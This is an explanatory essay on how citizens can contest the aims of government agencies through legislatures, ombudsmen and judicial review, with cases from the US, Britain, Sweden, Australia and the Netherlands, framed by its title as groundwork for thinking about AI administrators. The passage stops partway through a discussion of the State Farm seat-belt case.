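# Contesting the aims of government agencies through administrative law, and what would carry over to AI administrators

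## Who sets an agency's aims and what it means to contest them

Administrative law determines where a government agency stands in relation to the legislature and the chief executive, which procedures its officials must follow, and when a court may review their decisions. Richard Stewart's *Administrative Law in the Twenty-First Century* (2003) describes its traditional core as mainly negative, in that it keeps officials within the powers legislators gave them and protects private people from arbitrary treatment. But a citizen may still think an agency is pursuing the wrong aim, even if its officials have followed every procedure and stayed within their powers.

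Whether the law gives that citizen anywhere to take the complaint is an old question that now also applies to governments' use of AI. Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a federal inventory in which US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". An AI system that makes or applies public decisions also pursues aims, and the people who live under those decisions may dispute those aims.

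### Agencies, enabling statutes and rules

An agency is a public body, other than a legislature or a court, that runs a public programme or regulates some activity. Agencies inspect factories, license broadcasters and pay pensions. The US Congress created the first modern federal regulatory agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, in 1887 to regulate the railroads. An agency has only the powers that a legislature grants it through a law called its enabling statute, which usually states what the powers are for. In the Communications Act of 1934, for instance, Congress set up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make dependable communications services available, "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", "at reasonable charges".

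That clause leaves open which services, at what price, and at whose expense. Agencies decide much of this through rules, which are regulations that apply generally and bind people much as statutes do.

The FCC's work under this clause is called universal service, and Justice Elena Kagan recounted its history in the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies earn more in cities, where they can spread fixed costs over many more users, so without regulation they had reason to neglect rural customers. For decades regulators kept long-distance, business and urban rates high enough to subsidise local, residential and rural ones. In 1996 Congress replaced these hidden subsidies with an open one. Carriers now pay into a Universal Service Fund, and the FCC spends the money on discounts for low-income customers, on carriers in high-cost areas,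 on schools and libraries, and on rural health care.

### Where the aims come from

Congress sets an agency's aims by statute, and American courts check only lightly whether the statute gives enough guidance. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress may not delegate that power. Congress may still leave discretion to an agency if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it, a phrase that dates from a 1928 case. In practice, judges look for a general policy for the agency to follow and limits on the agency's power. They have also asked whether the statute's standards would let the courts and the public tell if the agency had followed the law. They expect more guidance where a power could affect the whole national economy than where it concerns a narrow technical matter.

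Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, challenged the universal-service scheme on this ground together with a carrier and several consumers. They argued that the carriers' contributions are taxes and that Congress must limit a tax with a number, such as a rate or a cap. Six justices disagreed. They read Congress's instruction that the FCC collect "sufficient" money as both a floor and a ceiling, and Congress had also named the beneficiaries and the criteria for choosing services. Kagan also objected that a numerical test would force judges to reject a tightly worded statute that lacked a number and accept one that contained a number but left the agency free in everything else.

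A Harvard Law Review comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's power to delegate lawmaking to agencies, "remarkably lax". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935. Congress can therefore set an aim as broad as preventing "unfair or deceptive" trade practices, which is one of the aims it has given the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *The Resource Allocation Role of Reviewing Courts* attributes the vagueness of statutes to legislators' limited knowledge, changing conditions and political constraints, so a vague aim need not be the result of carelessness.

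An agency has to settle what Congress leaves open. Its officials decide what the enacted words mean and how much each purpose counts when purposes conflict. They now have less freedom to decide what the words mean. From 1984 courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called Chevron deference, but the Supreme Court ended it in 2024 in *Loper Bright*. Officials still balance conflicting purposes, which requires judgments about values rather than a technical exercise. In a concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch, a critic of agency power, wrote that policymaking almost always requires tradeoffs between competing values, even when technical experts do it. He listed this among the possible reasons why government by neutral experts never came about.

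*Slaughter* concerned the President's power to direct agencies. Presidents have used such power for decades. In 1981 Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major proposed rules, with review by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which serves the President. Independent agencies were less subject to White House control. The standard example is the FTC, whose five commissioners serve seven-year terms. By statute, a President could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

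President Trump removed most of that distance in two steps. The first was Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), issued on 18 February 2025. It requires independent agencies to submit significant rules for White House review before publication, coordinate their "policies and priorities" with White House offices, and obtain OMB's clearance for their strategic plans. OMB may also adjust their spending to advance the President's priorities, as far as the law allows. Without permission, no executive branch employee may advance a reading of the law that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy and gives private people no right to enforce it.

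In March 2025, Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statutory causes and told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him, 6–3. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect such officials from removal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officers who execute the laws exercise the President's power, so the President must be able to remove them, and voters then know whom to blame. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that some decisions should depend on judgment and expertise, not only on who is in office. The majority left open whether the same holds for the Federal Reserve.

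A President still cannot change what Congress enacted. But a commissioner who can be removed over "priorities" has a strong reason to adopt the President's ranking of a statute's purposes, and the executive order already binds agency staff to the President's interpretation of the statute. An agency's working aims can therefore change substantially after an election even if its enabling statute stays the same. Another Harvard Law Review article, *The Making of Presidential Administration*, compares the handover from one President to the next to "regime change".

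### Four levels of contest

A person who objects to what an agency does may be objecting to the purpose the legislature enacted, the agency's reading of that purpose, the weight it gives to competing purposes, or the means it chose. The universal-service programme provides an example of each.

Suppose someone believes that people who live far from town should pay the full cost of their telephone lines. That person objects to the purpose Congress enacted, and the FCC cannot grant the objection because Congress told it to do the opposite. The objector needs either a new statute or a constitutional ruling against the old one. Consumers' Research sought a constitutional ruling. In December 2021 it asked the FCC to set the carriers' contribution at 0%, which would have stopped money from flowing into the fund, and argued that Congress had never validly granted the power to collect.

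An objector who accepts the purpose may still dispute how the agency interprets it. Congress described universal service as an "evolving level" of telecommunications services, which the FCC has to define from time to time. The agency must consider whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety, whether a substantial majority of residential customers have bought it, and whether carriers are deploying it in public networks. People can disagree in good faith about whether a new service qualifies. Their disagreement is about what the statute means, and courts consider that question theirs to decide. Consumers' Research argued that the FCC did not have to follow every one of the statute's criteria, but the Supreme Court read each one as mandatory.

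People can dispute how much weight the FCC gives each of its purposes because Congress gave it several. Congress listed six principles, including affordable rates, comparable service in rural areas, fair contributions from carriers, and access for schools, libraries and health care providers. These principles can conflict. Carriers may pass their contributions on to customers, so more money for rural networks can mean a higher bill for a poor household in a city. Someone can accept all six principles, and the FCC's reading of each, and still think the agency favours rural areas too much.

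Someone who fully shares the FCC's aims can still object to its means, such as how it collects and distributes the money. Each quarter the FCC divides the fund's projected expenses by the carriers' projected revenue, and every carrier pays that fraction of its own revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the fraction was 25.2%, so a carrier that expected to earn $100 million paid $25.2 million. Low-income customers usually receive a discount of $9.25 a month. A private non-profit company prepares the projections and handles the money.

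The definitions don't separate every case cleanly. The contribution rate is a means, but a rate of zero would defeat the purpose. The forum also affects how people frame their complaints. Courts will hear arguments about what a statute means. They will also check whether an agency struck a patently unreasonable balance between competing considerations, but according to *The Resource Allocation Role of Reviewing Courts*, they almost never overrule an agency on that ground. A litigant who really objects to how much weight the agency gave a consideration therefore has good reason to argue instead that it misread the statute or followed a faulty procedure.

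### Should citizens take their objections to the legislature or to the agency?

On one traditional view, all objections to an agency's aims belong with the legislature. Stewart gave this view its usual name in a 1975 article, *The Reformation of American Administrative Law*, when he described the agency as a "transmission belt". Legislators decide, the agency applies their decision to the people it affects, and judges check that the statute authorised whatever the agency imposed. The model took shape with the railroad commissions of the late nineteenth century, which had to hold trial-like hearings before they set rates. David Arkush explains that it rests on an ideal in which weighing policies is political work for the legislature, while agencies, like courts, apply the law to particular facts.

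If agencies worked like this, the conclusion would be hard to dispute, because voters elect legislators but not agency staff. An official who changed the agency's aim to please whoever came to the hearing would be overriding a democratic decision.

The factual premise is the weak point. Stewart recounts that during the New Deal of the 1930s, Congress gave new agencies statutes so open-ended that an agency could have vast discretion while staying well within the law. Even the universal-service statute, which is far more detailed than most New Deal laws, leaves the FCC to balance its six principles. James Landis, a leading New Deal administrator, offered a different defence in 1938. He compared regulators to business managers and held that the statutes already implied their public-interest aims, so experts had only to find suitable measures. His defence does not rescue the premise, because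 expertise in telephone networks can establish what a rural line costs but not how much of that cost a city household ought to pay.

A defender of the transmission belt can accept all of this and demand that Congress write more specific laws. Gorsuch makes roughly that demand in *Slaughter*, where he urges the Court to seriously enforce the ban on delegating legislative power. The position is coherent, because if Congress made the choices, it would again be the right place to contest them. But the Court had declined to tighten the doctrine only a year earlier, and citizens who must wait for new legislation may wait a very long time. Gorsuch himself notes that Congress can delegate a power by simple majority but may need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take it back, since a President who wants to keep the power can veto the bill.

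The *Slaughter* majority relies on another electoral route, in which voters can punish a President for what the agencies do. This gives the agencies' aims a democratic source, but an imprecise one, because one vote covers every agency at once. Nobody can use it to tell the FCC that libraries deserve more of the fund and rural carriers less.

The philosopher Henry Richardson argues in *Democratic Autonomy*, a book of the early 2000s, that legislatures delegate more than technical questions of means, and that agencies unavoidably reason about aims as well. Officials who do so hold a power over their fellow citizens that those citizens do not share. Richardson's concern is domination, roughly a position in which someone can interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives, even if that person is wise and kind. His remedy is for citizens to take part in the reasoning, working out reasonable compromises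 through fair procedures in which they try to find the correct answer together. He argues that this must extend to agency rulemaking.

David Estlund (2005), in *What's So Rickety?*, accepts much of Richardson's picture of politics but doubts its foundation. Richardson declines to argue that public deliberation produces good decisions, a claim he considers too "rickety" to support democracy. He bases democracy's legitimacy on the fairness of the procedure and on the participants' effort to find the truth, whether or not they succeed. Estlund answers that if fairness is what matters, a lottery among policies would be just as fair and much less trouble. He adds that respect for people's right to make their own mistakes cannot justify collective rule, because a majority's mistakes also affect people who voted against them. He would openly admit that deliberation is valuable partly because it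 tends to produce better policies under favourable conditions. Real voters often fall short of those conditions, but in his view this is an objection to the standard only if meeting it is impossible or asks too much of them.

Estlund's criticism bears only on why the public should take part, and it does not undermine Richardson's account of agencies. The reason for participation matters in practice because it determines what counts as failure. If the purpose is to share power fairly, participation fails when some groups have far more influence than others. If the purpose is to improve decisions, unequal turnout does less harm, as long as the agency hears the relevant facts and arguments.

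American experience casts more doubt on the fairness rationale. From the late 1960s, courts opened agency proceedings to environmental, consumer and civil-rights groups and required agencies to respond to the groups' submissions. Stewart calls this the interest-representation model and describes it as a surrogate for the political process. He also points out that the representatives are unelected and may not answer to the people they claim to speak for. He cites Richard Revesz's observation that concentrated industries have the resources to take part in more proceedings than dispersed consumers and environmentalists can. An agency can still learn from such a lopsided group, but it cannot claim that everyone had an equal say.

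The statute also limits Richardson's argument. The FCC may add principles to the six that Congress listed, but only if they are consistent with the rest of the Act. It could not lawfully decide that remote households must pay the full cost of their lines, however fair its deliberation. So the transmission-belt view is still right that objections to the enacted purpose belong with Congress. It fails for disputes over how to weigh the principles, and for disputes over how to read the statute to the extent that courts leave them to the agency, because in those disputes the agency makes a choice that Congress has not yet made.

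## Ombudsmen since 1809

An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about public bodies and reports on them, usually without power to overturn their decisions. The office is older than the modern regulatory agency. Citizens can use it to raise a single grievance without waiting for an election or a new statute, but in most countries the grievance must concern how officials acted, not what they were trying to achieve.

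### From Stockholm to Washington

By 1713 King Charles XII of Sweden had been abroad for almost 13 years, and his administration had fallen into disarray. That year, from Turkey, he created a Supreme Ombudsman to make sure that judges and officials obeyed the law and to prosecute those who did not. After a later king was deposed in 1809, a new constitution gave the parliament, the Riksdag, its own ombudsman, independent of the executive. The Riksdag elected the first, Lars Augustin Mannerheim, in 1810.

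Mannerheim and his successors worked as prosecutors, who either dropped a case or took the official to court. Complaints from the public mattered little at first. The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809* reports around 8,000 complaints in the first century, or about 80 a year. Over time the ombudsmen began to admonish officials for minor failings instead of charging them, and their work became mainly advisory. Axberger (2009), in *The Original Recipe*, wrote as a serving ombudsman that the office remains what its founders intended, Parliament's independent watchdog. That origin helps explain the office's limits, because an official who works for the legislature checks whether agencies obey its laws and has much less reason to ask whether those laws pursue the right aims.

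Britain adopted the idea in the *Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967*. The official's formal title is Parliamentary Commissioner for Administration. The same person now also handles complaints about the National Health Service in England, and the combined office is called the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. Early critics called the office the "Ombudsmouse" because they thought Parliament had made the new official too weak.

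Hawaii created the first governmental ombudsman in the United States in 1969, according to the International Ombudsman Association's *Understanding the Types of Ombudsman* (2015). Congress never set up a national one. The American Bar Association (2004) distinguishes a legislative ombuds, who belongs to the legislative branch and holds agencies accountable to the public, from an executive ombuds. Federal ombuds are mostly executive and work inside the agencies they examine.

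In 1990 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, urged the President and Congress to support ombudsmen in agencies that deal heavily with the public. ACUS's *The Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (Recommendation 2016-5) suggests that agencies and Congress consider creating more of them. It also asks ombudsmen to observe standards of independence, confidentiality and impartiality. But ACUS can only advise, and independence is hard to secure when an ombudsman's office and budget belong to the agency under scrutiny.

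### How a complaint proceeds

In Britain, a person who claims to have suffered injustice because of maladministration by a government department or another listed body can complain in writing to a member of the House of Commons, who decides whether to pass the complaint to the ombudsman. Since January 2025, victims of crime have been able to complain directly to the ombudsman about their experience as victims. Companies and associations may complain, but local authorities and most other public bodies may not. The complainant has twelve months from first learning of the matter to complain, although the ombudsman can waive the limit in special circumstances.

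The ombudsman then decides whether to investigate. Anyone who could have gone to a court or tribunal must normally do that instead, unless it would be unreasonable to expect it. If the ombudsman investigates, the head of the department and any official named in the complaint may comment on the allegations. The investigation takes place in private and does not stop the department from continuing what it was doing.

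The ombudsman can require ministers and officials to produce documents and answer questions, and can summon witnesses as a court can. They cannot refuse on grounds of official secrecy. The main exception is the Cabinet, whose proceedings the ombudsman may not see. A government often settles its priorities there, so an investigator may be able to read every letter a department sent about a policy but not a record of the discussion in which ministers chose it.

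After an investigation, the ombudsman reports to the member of Parliament and the department, and usually recommends a remedy such as an apology or a payment. The department does not have to comply. If an injustice seems unlikely to be remedied, the ombudsman may lay a special report before both Houses, which then decide whether to act.

Departments have often given way even though the ombudsman's findings do not bind them. The foreword to Kirkham's survey of the office's first forty years concludes that this had not significantly reduced the office's effectiveness. The office's first major investigation, in 1967–68, concerned British survivors of the Sachsenhausen concentration camp whom the Foreign Office had refused compensation. The ombudsman found maladministration, and the government paid them.

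Under the 1967 Act the British ombudsman cannot open an investigation without a complaint. Swedish ombudsmen have carried out inspections since the beginning, and the Australian and Dutch ombudsmen can also start inquiries on their own initiative. This difference matters for disputes about aims because an agency that gives one of its purposes too little weight may harm thousands of people slightly without giving any of them a grievance distinct enough to take to a member of Parliament.

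### Where an ombudsman has to stop

Parliament never defined maladministration. When the bill was before the Commons in 1966, the minister in charge, Richard Crossman, gave an open-ended list that included bias, neglect, delay and incompetence. UK Government's *CHG1205*, a page of guidance for tax officials, adds poor decision making and inadequate service. All of these concern how an official handles a matter. In an explanation reproduced in Legal Action Group's *The meaning of maladministration*, Crossman excluded discretionary decisions that were properly made but that the complainant merely dislikes.

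Section 12(3) of the 1967 Act puts that explanation into law. It provides that nothing in the Act authorises or requires the ombudsman to question the merits of a decision a department took within its discretion and without maladministration. Parliament used almost the same words for complaints about health bodies in the *Health Service Commissioners Act 1993*.

A hypothetical British agency like the FCC might have a fund to divide between rural telephone networks and libraries. If its staff lost a library's application or took two years to answer it, the ombudsman could investigate and recommend redress. If they answered promptly and explained that they preferred to spend the money on rural networks, the library would have a real objection to how the agency weighs its purposes, but the ombudsman could do nothing about it.

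Section 12(3) protects only decisions taken without maladministration, so an ombudsman who finds a fault in how an agency handled a case may also examine the decision it affected. Ignoring relevant evidence can be such a fault, and an agency that ignores evidence about one of its purposes has usually given that purpose too little weight. But if an agency considers all the evidence and commits no other procedural fault, the ombudsman cannot question how it ranks its purposes, even if many people reject the ranking.

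Swedish ombudsmen may also recommend changes to statutes to the Riksdag or the government, according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *A Parliamentary agency*. Under the constitution of 1809, the ombudsman was already expected to point out obscurities in legislation. Each ombudsman may now also make a submission to the Riksdag about an issue that came up in supervision. A complaint about one official's decision can therefore lead to a proposal to amend the statute behind it. Amendment is the only remedy when the objection is to the statute's purpose. The nearest British provision lets the ombudsman lay general reports about the office's work before Parliament. Because the Swedish ombudsmen's task is to supervise how officials apply the law, they are more likely to propose repairs to a statute that works badly than to question its purpose.

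### The British state pension age

A long dispute over pensions shows how the merits limit works. From the 1940s British women could draw the state pension at 60 and men at 65. In 1995 Parliament decided to raise the women's age to 65 in stages from 2010, and in 2011 it accelerated the change and raised the age for both sexes to 66. Women born in the 1950s complained that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had not told them about the changes properly or in time.

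The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman began to investigate in 2018, published findings on maladministration in 2021 and completed the inquiry with *Women's State Pension age* (2024). The inquiry covered only how DWP had communicated the rise in the pension age. The ombudsman recognised that some women were angry and distressed about the higher age, but wrote, "We cannot consider the financial consequences of changes in the law". For a woman who had expected a pension at 60, those consequences could be the loss of several years of payments. The ombudsman could assess only the harm caused by not having known sooner.

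The ombudsman found that DWP's publicity met the expected standard until 2004. In August 2005, when the department decided what to do next, it took too little account of research showing that people needed information tailored to them. An internal proposal in November 2006 suggested writing directly to the women affected, but the department did not act on it until December 2007. The letters started in April 2009. The ombudsman concluded that they should have started in December 2006, 28 months earlier.

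The ombudsman reasoned that DWP itself had come to regard letters as necessary, and would probably have done so earlier if it had handled the question properly. The ombudsman did not claim that DWP had a general duty to write to people individually, or that letters were the only effective method. Judging the department by its own decision is a sensible way to respect the merits limit, but a department that had never thought of writing to anyone might have escaped criticism.

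The ombudsman found that the complainants had lost chances to make informed decisions but had suffered no direct financial loss, and considered compensation of £1,000 to £2,950 each appropriate. It sent the report to Parliament and, unusually, asked Parliament to intervene and agree a remedy for the women.

In December 2024 the government accepted the finding of maladministration, apologised for the delay and refused to pay compensation. Campaigners challenged the refusal in court in March 2025. During the case it emerged that officials had left a 2007 DWP research report out of their advice to ministers, and in November 2025 the government agreed to decide again. It announced the result on 29 January 2026. UK Government's *Government's new decision* (2026) repeats the apology and again refuses compensation.

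The government mainly argues that an earlier letter would have made no difference to most of the women. The 2007 research on pension forecasts that DWP posted to millions of people found that 59% of women in their fifties, and 30% of people in their forties, had read at least part of theirs. The women were split about equally between the two age groups, so the government takes roughly 45% as an indication of how many would have read a letter. It adds that most of the women already knew the state pension age was rising, and that nobody can now reliably establish what each woman knew twenty years ago.

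These figures are a reason not to pay every woman born in the 1950s the same amount. They are a weaker reason to pay no one, since 45% is a large minority. The research suggests that the people who read such letters were often those who already knew most about pensions, so fewer than 45% would have learned something new. But some would have, and the government says that identifying them would be impractical and poor value for taxpayers. That is a judgment about how to weigh redress against public money, and the ombudsman cannot overrule it.

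The position has not changed since. UK Parliament's *State Retirement Pensions* (2026) records that the MP Roz Savage asked in October 2026 what the ombudsman's findings implied for financial redress, and that the minister Torsten Bell answered by referring to the January decision.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

Two inquiries published in 2017 tested how well ombudsmen could deal with large-scale schemes for recovering benefits. The Australian scheme, widely known as Robodebt, was largely automated. A computer system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had told the welfare agency. Recipients had to explain any discrepancy. If they did not, the agency could treat the averaged figure as their real income and demand money back, even from people whose earnings had varied widely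 during the year.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an inquiry on its own initiative and reported in April 2017. The Ombudsman criticised unclear letters, poor support for people who struggled with the online system, and inadequate planning, and recommended improvements to all three. The Ombudsman also accepted that the agency could reasonably ask recipients to explain a discrepancy, but did not settle whether averaged income could lawfully prove a debt. The scheme later failed in court because it could not. Ministers and officials cited the report to defend the scheme.

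The Royal Commission that examined Robodebt in 2023 found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office during the ombudsman's inquiry, and it recommended a statutory duty for departments to assist the ombudsman. The failure was therefore partly the departments' fault and not only a result of the limits of the ombudsman's role. But the episode also shows that an inquiry that concentrates on how a programme treats people can make a scheme that should not exist look sounder than it is, for example when an ombudsman proposes better letters.

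The Dutch ombudsman was more severe. In a report of August 2017, whose title translates as *No Power Play but Fair Play*, he examined the cases of more than 200 families whose childcare benefits the tax authority had stopped because it suspected fraud around a childminding agency. The authority had demanded evidence from the parents and then left many waiting far too long for an answer. He called this treatment disproportionately harsh and urged the authority to compensate the parents. He criticized how the authority treated families in pursuit of fraud but did not question the aim of fighting it.

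The ombudsman's early report was right about far more people than the families it covered, but large-scale compensation came only after journalists and members of parliament had pursued the affair for years. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

### The closures at the US Department of Homeland Security

A department that can refuse an ombudsman's advice may still be unable to remove the ombudsman. Britain's ombudsman serves a single term of up to seven years and can be dismissed for misbehaviour only if both Houses of Parliament request it. The salary comes from a standing fund, so ministers cannot stop it in an annual budget. In Sweden the Riksdag elects the ombudsmen under the constitution, and the *Instrument of Government* obliges officials to give them the information they request. American ombuds inside a department have much less protection, as events at the Department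 of Homeland Security (DHS) showed in 2025.

Congress requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) both to protect the country and to ensure that its security work does not diminish civil rights and civil liberties. Congress also created three offices inside DHS to support the second aim. One ombudsman helps people who have problems with the immigration service, and another, established in 2019, investigates complaints from people in immigration detention. The third office, for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, is not called an ombudsman but has a wider remit than either. It must periodically review the department's policies, and related laws, to see whether DHS gives civil liberties adequate consideration. Few complaint bodies have so direct a mandate to question how an agency weighs its aims.

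On 21 March 2025 DHS ordered all 309 employees of the three offices to stop work and announced the offices' "dissolution". It justified this in two memoranda to the Office of Personnel Management, the federal personnel agency, by saying that the offices' functions "do not advance the national security mission of DHS". Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief for three organisations that sued, quotes the memoranda. DHS had in effect ranked one statutory aim above another and then closed the offices that could have objected.

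The brief is one side's account, but many of its figures come from government disclosures and testimony. The detention ombudsman received 12,664 complaints in 2023 and 280 in the months after the closure. Its case managers had collected most complaints in person at detention centres, but they no longer visited, and the office now accepted complaints only in English and through a website. The civil rights office received nearly 6,000 complaints in the same period and made no policy recommendations to any part of DHS.

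The lawsuit has had limited success. On 23 May 2025 the court declined to block the dismissals but ordered DHS to state publicly that the offices remained open, which it did the same day. The court denied a preliminary injunction as moot in July and refused to reconsider in March 2026, according to *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security's Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*, a page by Democracy Forward, another of the plaintiffs' legal teams. DHS had promised to hire new staff, but by December 2025 the three offices had only six full-time employees in total. In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for a final judgment that the dissolution violated the Administrative Procedure Act and the constitutional separation of powers, and the government filed its own motion. Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, a case summary current in June 2026, lists no ruling on either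 motion.

In May 2026 DHS confirmed that the detention ombudsman's office had shut. A spokesperson blamed Congress, which had just passed a funding law that left out some immigration enforcement. But *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (WEKU, 2026) points out that the law did not require the closure. The office had already shrunk from more than 100 employees at the start of 2025 to five a year later. In Romero and Pecorin's *Independent agency overseeing misconduct in immigration detention facilities shut down* (2026), Anthony Enriquez, a lawyer for one of the plaintiffs, says that Congress has never repealed the statute and that the office must therefore exist.

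## Judicial review of official purposes since the nineteenth century

In judicial review, a person asks a court to decide whether a public body acted lawfully. The court can annul the decision, whereas an ombudsman who thinks a department has misused a power can only recommend a remedy. One ground for annulment is improper purpose, where an official used a power for a purpose other than the one the legislature granted it for. Unlike a complaint of maladministration, a claim of improper purpose concerns what the official was trying to achieve.

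Olowofoyeku, in *Ex parte World Development Movement*, describes several clear cases of officials using powers for improper purposes. Sydney's municipal council could acquire land to widen streets, but in 1925 judges would not let it use that power to profit from rising land values. In the 1970s Britain's Home Secretary tried to make up a shortfall in fees by revoking television licences that people had renewed early, and lost in court. In the 1990s Somerset's county council used a power to manage land for the benefit of its area to ban deer hunting because it was cruel, and also lost. Many people would have supported some of these aims, but the legislature had not granted the powers for those purposes.

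### The French match factories

French judges developed the doctrine early. In 1872 France created a state monopoly on matches. A manufacturer pointed out in the Conseil d'Etat's *Laumonnier-Carriol* case that the law allowed the government to close existing factories only after expropriating them and paying compensation. On 10 April 1874 the prefect of the Oise, the national government's representative in that area, declared that a match factory at Saintines no longer legally existed. He relied on his powers over dangerous and unhealthy workplaces, which did not require him to compensate the owner.

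The owner, Pariset, challenged the order before the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, which annulled it on 26 November 1875. The prefect had the power to close dangerous factories, but he had used this safety power on the finance minister's instructions to save the state money, a purpose for which the legislature had not granted it. French lawyers call this fault *détournement de pouvoir*, roughly "diversion of power".

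Pariset could prove his case because the prefect was carrying out a minister's instructions. The same motive would have been much harder to prove if the prefect had first commissioned a report on fire hazards.

### Padfield and the price of milk

The best-known British statement of the doctrine comes from a dispute among dairy farmers. Farmers in England and Wales had to sell their milk to the Milk Marketing Board, which set a price for each of eleven regions. Farmers in the south-east received the highest price because their milk cost least to transport, but they got only 1.19 pence a gallon more than the lowest-paid region and thought the difference should be about 3½ pence. The Board had a fixed sum to share out each year, so a rise for them meant less for farmers elsewhere. The south-eastern farmers had pressed their case for about ten years and had no hope of winning a majority on the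 Board.

Parliament had provided another route in the Agricultural Marketing Act 1958. The minister could refer a complaint to a committee of investigation and, if the committee found that the Board was acting against the public interest, could order a change. Padfield and two other farmers asked for a referral, but the minister refused. His officials told them that he had "unfettered discretion" and that farmers should settle the matter through the Board's democratic machinery. The officials had also warned that if the committee upheld the complaint, people would expect the minister to act on it.

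In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1968), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against a minister who had refused to refer farmers' complaint about milk prices to a committee of investigation. Lord Reid reasoned that Parliament must have granted this discretion to promote "the policy and objects of the Act", which judges determine by reading the Act as a whole, and that a minister who uses it to thwart them acts unlawfully. Parliament had forced farmers to sell their milk to a board that a majority of them controlled, and it had created the committee in case that majority abused its position. By leaving the minority to seek a remedy from the board, the minister removed this safeguard. Lord Reid added that a minister could not avoid review by giving no reasons, because a court could still infer from the circumstances that the refusal had frustrated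 the Act.

Lord Morris read the Act differently. Where Parliament wanted to impose a duty on the minister, it had written "shall", but it had left him to direct whether a complaint went to the committee. Lord Morris called that language "purely permissive". In his view, the minister had to consider the complaint properly and could then refuse to refer it.

Hansard (1968), the official record of Parliament, shows that eight days after the judgment the minister, Fred Peart, told the House of Commons he was referring the complaint to the committee. The committee upheld it, but in 1969 Peart's successor declined to act on the report. Lord Reid had already accepted that outcome, writing that a minister who believed other public interests outweighed the farmers' complaint would be bound to refuse, and that the court could not interfere. The farmers' real objection was to how the Board weighed one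 region against another. They won the right to have that objection examined, but a minister still made the final choice.

### The Pergau Dam

Padfield and his colleagues had their own incomes at stake, but in the Pergau Dam case a campaign group with no financial interest successfully challenged a government spending decision.

An Act of 1980 allowed the Foreign Secretary to give aid for the purpose of promoting another country's development or economy, or its people's welfare. The High Court's judgment in *Ex parte World Development Movement Ltd* (1994) recounts how the government used this power to fund a hydroelectric dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia. On 15 March 1989 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered Malaysia up to £68.25 million towards the dam, subject to a full economic appraisal. Britain had first promised money for it while negotiating an arms deal with Malaysia worth over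 £1 billion, according to *Lord Sumption and Judicial Responsibility* (Adams, 2012). Sixteen days after Thatcher's offer, the British builders raised their estimate of the dam's cost from £316 million to £397 million, and economists in the government's aid department concluded that it was no longer worth building.

By early 1991 the estimate had reached £417 million and the British contribution £108 million. Sir Tim Lankester, the department's most senior official, calculated that the dam would cost Malaysia over £100 million more than gas turbines, so the aid would at best offset the extra cost. He advised against funding the dam and asked for a written ministerial direction before he would spend anything. Foreign Secretary Douglas Hurd gave the direction because he thought breaking a Prime Minister's promise would damage relations with Malaysia.

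The World Development Movement, which campaigned for better British aid, asked the High Court to declare the decision unlawful. It first had to show a "sufficient interest". The judges found that it had one, citing its expertise, the importance of the issue and the likely absence of any other responsible challenger. Olowofoyeku objects that if this group could sue, anyone in the country could. He would rather leave a gap for Parliament to fill. But misspent foreign aid seldom harms an identifiable person in Britain, so on his approach ministers could ignore the statutory purpose with little risk of a lawsuit.

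Hurd lost. Lord Justice Rose agreed that a Foreign Secretary could decide how much weight to give political, commercial and diplomatic considerations, but only if the grant had a development purpose within the Act. On the officials' evidence, there was no economic argument for the dam. Hurd's counsel pointed out that the word "sound" does not appear in the Act. Rose replied that if Parliament had meant to fund unsound development, it would have said so expressly.

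Malaysia still got its dam. Hurd told the Commons in December 1994 that he would not appeal and that the government would pay the remaining instalments from funds outside the 1980 Act (Hansard 1994). He also moved three other doubtful projects out of the aid budget, including a metro in Ankara and a television studio in Indonesia. This released £65.5 million over two years for other aid, although the government did not repay the £24 million it had already spent on Pergau. The released money was a gain for a group that wanted aid to go to poor people, even though the court could not stop the government from financing the dam another way.

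### What makes an American rule arbitrary

American judges seldom strike down a rule explicitly for improper purpose. They usually ask whether it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", a standard from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The leading case on this standard concerned seat belts.

In 1977 the federal road safety agency ordered carmakers to phase in either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically, to protect people who do not buckle up. The agency estimated in 1980 that these devices would save 9,000 lives a year. In 1981, under a new President, it withdrew the order. Carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently, so the agency no longer expected much benefit for a cost of about $1 billion.

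The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary. Justice Byron White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, wrote that an agency's rule is normally arbitrary if the agency did any of the following:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
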